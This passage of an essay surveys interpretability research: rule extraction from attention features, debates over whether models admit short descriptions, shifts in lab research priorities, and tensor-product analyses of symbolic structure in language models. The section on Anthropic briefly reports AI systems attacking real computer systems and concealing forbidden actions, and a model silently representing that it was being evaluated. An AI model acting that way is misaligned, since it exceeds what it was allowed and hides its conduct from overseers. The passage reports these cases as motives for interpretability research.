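In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Dan Friedman and colleagues returned to something close to the rule extraction of the 1990s. They took features from the attention layers of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and tried to write rules stating which earlier words activate each feature and which next words the feature makes more likely.

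Their simplest rules link a pair of items to an outcome whatever comes between them. If the text contains a Canadian city and later "speaks", for example, the model should favour "English". They called these skip-gram rules, and about 100 of them were enough to describe most features well. A second kind, which they called absence rules, apply only if some other word is missing. For example, "English" should not follow if the city is Montreal. A few features followed counting rules, which depend on whether one word has occurred more than a certain number of times, or more often than another.

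Absence rules arise from the way attention works. An attention head gives each earlier token a score s, and that token's share of the attention is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the tokens. Suppose that "Toronto" has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0. "Toronto" then gets 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or 88%, of the attention. Adding "Montreal" with a score of 4 reduces that share to 7.39/(7.39 + 1 + 54.6), or about 12%. The old rule stops working even though no connection from "Montreal" to "English" has changed. This is a soft constraint of the kind Smolensky described. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features needed absence rules. A person who looks only at the texts that activate a feature will easily miss these rules, because the blocking word does not occur in those texts.

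Formal rules, written in terms of words and kinds of words, described most of these features. But 100 rules is a lot for one feature, and at that rate a layer with 10,000 features needs a million. In higher layers, the conditions of a rule are themselves features that need their own rules. A person could read any one of these rules but couldn't use them all to work out what the model will do.

### The case against short descriptions

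Some researchers think such numbers will not fall. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that it may be impossible to compress a model that fills terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A long book takes up about a megabyte, so a book-length explanation of a one-terabyte model would have to be a million times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also grouped neural networks with other complex systems, which scientists usually study from the top down instead of part by part, and pointed to the modest results of years of interpretability research.

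That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network that adds modulo 113 also has far more weights than its description has symbols. The length of a description depends on how much of the detail in the weights matters to the behaviour being described, and nobody knows how much does in a language model.

In December 2025, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe. Neel Nanda, listed first on the announcement, had led the work on modular addition.

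*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim. Its main evidence is how much simpler the best circuits have become. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and gives the other. This rule is easy to state, but carrying it out took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and the explanation left out the MLP blocks. Three years later, a group at OpenAI trained models in which almost every weight is zero, and could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

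One of these circuits closes quoted text in computer code, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one. Its steps are very nearly the rule a programmer would give. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another detects whether they are single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text.

*An Ambitious Vision* acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers built new models to be readable rather than interpreting an existing one. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models were also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. The essay also concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests its author can devise, so the field has to measure progress with weaker tests. Its author thinks full understanding "might not even be possible" but that pursuing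 it is worth a large bet.

A commenter on the essay gave a more careful argument that it is unattainable. AI systems take on much of the world's detail, which is more than any person can hold in mind. A person might need only to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time, but being certain of an answer would still require all the detail, because one would have to show that no structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but lost confidence because researchers keep finding heads that work against the right answer and heads that take over when others are switched off. Both kinds occur in the circuit for "Mary", where backup heads take over if the heads that supply the name are switched off.

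This is a strong reason to doubt that we can be certain of a network's rules, but a weaker reason to doubt that the rules can be short. A backup head makes it harder to prove by experiment what the main head does, but a rule can mention backups, as engineers' descriptions of aircraft do. Not everyone is pessimistic about large models. Cammarata, who thinks most neurons have one main function, expects that AI agents can now study a network's circuits at a scale that people never could.

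It is also unclear what a complete description would list. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) came to think that the field is really confused about matters it had treated as details, above all where one circuit ends and another begins. Without an agreed way to divide a network's computation into parts, two researchers could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether a description was short, or even finished.

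### Anthropic changes its priorities

On December 3, 2026, the team that had traced the computation of 36 + 59 announced a change in its own priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long focused mainly on understanding networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at "different levels of abstraction".

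Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading only their output may miss more of what matters. Claude and other systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. An investigator in such a case wants to know what the model represented when it acted, which doesn't require explaining everything else it can do.

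Anthropic had published one method suited to that narrower aim in May. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into English text, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text. The method was used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this.

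These passages are descriptions at Smolensky's conceptual level, and the rebuilding measures how precise they are. But they are not rules, because each describes the network's state at one moment without stating what follows from it. The training also doesn't directly reward passages for being true. The knowledge of how words correspond to activations is stored in the weights of another large network, so the method moves some of the complexity there instead of removing it.

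Reasons of urgency are not evidence that a complete description is impossible, because they would apply equally if it were possible but twenty years away. The decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind show that two of the groups best placed to judge no longer expect a complete description soon enough to plan around it.

### Facts and procedures

Part of the difficulty is permanent, because a language model's output depends on a vast number of unrelated facts, such as people's dates of birth. No rule derives one person's birthday from another's, so a complete description has to list them. The work on storing facts in MLP blocks showed that weights can store such facts in about as little space as any method could. No description of these facts, in any vocabulary, can therefore be much shorter than the weights that store them.

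The compactness claim is therefore true of large language models as a whole, but it would be just as true of a classical program that contained as much knowledge. An encyclopaedia rewritten as a hundred million productions would still consist of rules, even though it would be too long for anyone to survey. A classicist can accept the claim in this form without conceding any part of the classical view.

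The claim divides the two sides only if it is about procedures, such as how a network adds, chooses a verb or works out which name to give. Each readable circuit that researchers have found weakens that claim. The descriptions of these circuits are short, and some use concepts that an ordinary person would recognise. But they are a selected sample, because researchers choose tasks that have a tidy answer, and those who used circuit tracing found the results unsatisfactory for three-quarters of their prompts. Nobody has comparable descriptions of how a model judges whether an argument is convincing or a joke is funny, which are closer to what Smolensky meant by intuition. It would be rash to infer that such descriptions exist because researchers can describe how a model handles quotation marks.

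In hypothesis 8c, Smolensky also claimed that complete, formal and precise descriptions would be tractable at the level of units and weights. In one sense they are, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can calculate exactly what the model will do. But Smolensky also wanted descriptions that explain what a network does, and large networks currently have no complete and tractable description of that kind at either level.

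## Do language models build symbol structures inside their vectors?

In 1990, Smolensky wrote that the learning methods of the day did not seem powerful enough for networks to learn to represent language. If they became powerful enough, he wrote, someone would still have to explain how the networks did it, and he expected the explanation to need something like his tensor products. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026), he, R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos and Tal Linzen looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to contain them.

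### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues first looked for tensor products, with letters as fillers and positions as roles, in a recurrent network that they had trained to reverse lists of up to six letters. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten trained copies reversed every test list correctly, so the vector must contain both the letters and their order. To find out how, the researchers used a method called DISCOVER:

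1. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions that the network distinguishes.
2. Write a tensor product formula with an adjustable vector for every letter and every role, and an adjustable linear map that gives the result the right size.
3. Adjust all these numbers until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's.
4. On new lists, give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's, and count how often the output is still correct.

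They tried five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Second | 6 |
| Right to left | Third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | Second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| No positions | Present | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, the formula worked almost perfectly. Even in the worst of the ten copies, the decoder failed on only one of the 5,000 test lists. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense for a task that starts from the end of the list, and left-to-right roles did badly.

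The formula could easily have failed, because nothing in a recurrent network's design forces its vectors to obey the equations the formula implies. With left-to-right roles, for example, taking the vector for Q M Z, subtracting the one for Q S and adding the one for V S must give the vector for V M Z. Having more numbers to adjust doesn't guarantee success. The neighbours scheme, which Rumelhart and McClelland had used for verbs, has 729 roles but always did worse than the bidirectional scheme with 21.

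McCoy and colleagues then tested four network designs on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. The bidirectional formula's average accuracy was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations and 0.973 for the other. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, a formula without positions also worked fairly well.

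### From lists to language models

A language model has no single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop. They guessed that it might summarise the sentence, since it is the first vector the model computes after reading every word. They took these vectors from seven open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, and trained separate decoders to reconstruct the sentences from them. A formula with the roles subject, verb and object let the decoders reconstruct every sentence like "The spy helped the poet". For longer sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order worked better than grammatical roles, even for decoders trained to produce a grammatical analysis.

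These decoders are not part of the language models, so their success doesn't show that the models use the structure. The researchers therefore tested GPT-OSS itself on six tasks: solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, making a sentence passive, putting it in the present tense, and turning it into a question. They replaced the model's vectors with the formula's in all 25 layers, for every token from the first one that could differ between problems onward, and let the rest of the model produce the answer. In the best role scheme, a token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones, each in a role suited to the task. The largest loss of accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

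That is a very small loss, but the researchers counted correct answers, whether or not they matched the unmodified model's. GPT-OSS solves 76% of the syllogisms. A modified model that also solved 76% could disagree with it on 48% of them if the two failed on entirely different problems. The real disagreement is probably much smaller, but the published figures don't show whether the formula reproduces the model's mistakes, the cases where a soft process should differ most from a rule.

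The formula is also short only when its numbers are left out. In the GPT-OSS experiments, each filler vector has 100 numbers, each role vector has 50, and each of the model's own vectors has 2,880. For each task, the linear map therefore contains 100 × 50 × 2,880 = 14.4 million adjustable numbers per layer, or 360 million over 25 layers. These numbers mainly specify where each combination lies in the model's activation space, so they don't undermine the claim about structure, but there are far too many of them for anyone to work out an answer from the formula by hand.

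### Editing one part

A tensor product representation is a sum, so researchers can change one part of it by subtracting the vector for one pairing and adding the vector for another. For instance, they can change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 by subtracting the vector for "3 as the second number" and adding the vector for "8 as the second number". The answer should change from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%.

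When the researchers edited only a word's own vector, they could still replace the word about as well as before but could no longer move it reliably. The model evidently stores information about structure across the vectors of many tokens.

McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed grammar or only word order. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" onto "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change is different. An edit calculated for one sentence almost never worked on the other. Mismatched edits worked more often with relative clauses, in the worst case 39% and 61% of the time, compared with 98% and 100% for matched edits. The model's roles therefore seem to be mostly grammatical, perhaps with some word order mixed in.

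### Pairings that the formula had not met

A formula could succeed by learning a separate vector for each pairing, such as "spy as subject", with no reusable parts. To rule this out, the researchers fitted the formula without some pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on them. If a network has an unrelated code for every pairing, the leftover letters can only be matched to the leftover places at random. With n unfamiliar pairings, the chance of getting them all right is 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pairings and 1/24 for four.

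They first checked this reasoning on two artificial networks whose codes they knew. The formula generalised well for the network with reusable parts but failed completely for the other. It then clearly beat the random baseline for nearly all the letter networks, all seven language models, and five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS.

The exception was arithmetic, where the formula scored 0.43, slightly worse than chance, in a preliminary check with two unfamiliar pairings. It scored at least 0.94 on the other five tasks. It is odd that the task with the simplest rules fit worst. The studies that found numbers arranged on a helix, or many overlapping rules of thumb, suggest that a language model may not treat a number as a symbol that fills a slot, which could explain the poor fit.

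The formula worked on the full-stop vectors only with a penalty for using more dimensions than it needed. In the three models used to set the penalty, accuracy rose from 0 to between 0.86 and 0.90. The final tests on lists used different pairings from those used to choose the penalty, so the result isn't simply a product of tuning.

The researchers withheld the pairings only from the formula, so the test measures how well the formula generalises. A network may have reusable parts in its vectors and still fail on combinations that were absent from its own training. Najoung Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise the vectors only for combinations that occur in the data.

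### Attention heads that handle variables

DISCOVER describes vectors but not how a network produces or uses them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied that processing in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model two sequences of arbitrary words with the same pattern, either ABA or ABB, and an unfinished third sequence. After "cat sun cat" and "pen lake pen", for example, "door milk" should continue with "door". The model was right 95% of the time.

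They found three kinds of attention head, which work in this order:

1. Symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it repeats.
2. Symbolic induction heads use the completed examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that this variable stands for in the unfinished example.

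The researchers tested this account by copying activations between pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other, and the output shifted as predicted. When they switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the less important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

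This is similar to how a program looks up the value of a variable. But the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained traces of the particular word, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model carries out the three steps only approximately. They suggested the traces might explain why a model's reasoning depends partly on what it is reasoning about.

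Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, reproduced part of this result in small networks trained from scratch. The symbol abstraction heads appeared again, but the other two kinds did not. Instead, the network applied the rule by gradually rotating the vectors for the two words until the right one was in position to be read out. As with the two exclusive-or networks, one rule described the answers of systems that worked differently inside. (Webb was also an author of the earlier study, so this isn't an independent replication.)

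Whether a network developed such variables depended on its training data. Li and Webb swapped the internal code for A with the one for B and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule required. Networks trained on 100 different tokens and two rules solved the task, but their answers changed this way only 5% of the time. With ten rules, they did so 95% of the time. With enough variety in the training data, even a plain network without attention reached 100%.

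Some connectionists welcome results of this kind. According to *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, it is an old connectionist view that people learn to manipulate symbols with effort, and that both people and networks can internalise approximations of symbol systems.

### Eliminate, implement or approximate?

Smolensky's view, limitivism, is that networks match symbol systems only in some ideal limit. McCoy and colleagues conclude that this is more likely to be right than either of two rival views. Eliminativists would explain thinking without symbols, and implementationalists expect a network that thinks to carry out a symbol system exactly.

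The case against eliminativism is good, at least for these tasks. If "subject" and "object" were only an observer's loose summary, edits calculated in those terms would not change the output so predictably. An eliminativist can fairly point out that a simple program could solve all of these tasks, and McCoy and colleagues accept that much of language is less tidy.

Their case against implementationalism is weaker. They argue partly that the edits succeeded 90.3% of the time, whereas a true symbol system would presumably have allowed 100%. But the failures may come from the formula. The researchers chose the roles themselves and used the same ones in every layer, although they thought the layers probably encode different things. Left-to-right roles lowered the score for the networks that reversed lists, and a wrong choice of roles would lower it even for a network that implements symbols perfectly.

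The other argument comes from the decoder that read GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's vectors, even though the researchers had trained it only on real ones. They infer that the real vectors contain an imperfect version of the structure, that the decoder learned to rely on it, and that the formula supplies it without the imperfections. A poor fit can't easily explain the higher score, because it should make the decoder's results worse.

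The formula has an advantage, however, because the researchers calculate its vector from the sentence itself. If the model sometimes loses information about an adjective before it reaches the full stop, the formula's vector will include an adjective that the real vector lacks. The result would then show that the model loses information, as classical programs with limited memory also do. The real vectors may also contain other information that the model needs to predict the next word.

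Even if the vectors are imprecise, an implementationalist can reply that a digital computer runs its program exactly although its voltages vary, because small variations don't affect the output of later circuits. The dispute therefore depends on whether the deviations affect the rest of the language model. A good test would be to put the idealised vectors into GPT-OSS and see which of its answers change. If it stopped making certain kinds of mistake, such as accepting invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, the deviations would be part of how it reasons. A separately trained decoder can't show whether the deviations affect GPT-OSS's own answers.

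The traces of particular words that Yang and colleagues found are better evidence for limitivism than the average success rate, because they show how the network departs from a symbol system. But neither finding shows that there is a limit. In Smolensky's circuit model, one can calculate how the answers approach the circuit laws as the temperature falls, but McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the relevant limit for language models is more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or less noise. Li and Webb come closest to identifying a limit. In their networks, swapping the codes for A and B almost never produced the other rule's answer after training on 200 examples, but always did after 100,000.

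No published reply to McCoy and colleagues seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A companion paper that McCoy co-wrote, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), connects the same filler-role structure with other interpretability methods. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their formula includes all the major rival schemes for binding fillers to roles as special cases. Its success therefore supports binding in general rather than tensor products in particular.

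### Is the exactness claim true?

In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy and Webb, reserved symbols mainly for describing the problem that a system solves. In an example they took from the neuroscientist David Marr, this is like explaining flight by aerodynamics rather than by feathers and muscles. They argued that using symbols to describe the process as well would require new kinds of evidence, such as a better understanding of how networks produce their behaviour.

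The edits and the attention heads are evidence of that kind. If subtracting "polite" from the object and adding it to the subject changes the sentence as predicted, then "subject" belongs in an account of how the model works, at least as an approximation. Symbols therefore explain more about how language models work than Griffiths and colleagues were ready to accept a year earlier.

The exactness claim, that rules in ordinary concepts never describe a network perfectly, is false of the small exclusive-or network. No one has yet produced a perfect description of this kind for a language model. But McCoy and colleagues got within a few percentage points of the model's accuracy on six tasks, and nobody has shown that the remaining gap comes from the model rather than from their formula. So the claim is plausible for language models but unproven. These tasks are also where the claim was most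 likely to fail, because each has a simple symbolic solution. Smolensky made the claim about intuition, for which no one has a comparable measurement.

The classicist's answer to Smolensky's coffee example was to write separate rules for separate contexts. McCoy and colleagues did something similar by giving a word a different role in each later token's vector. This worked well, but for the short Python programs it took 3,771 roles. If adding roles can make the description as accurate as anyone likes, the remaining objection is that it is too long, which concerns the compactness claim.
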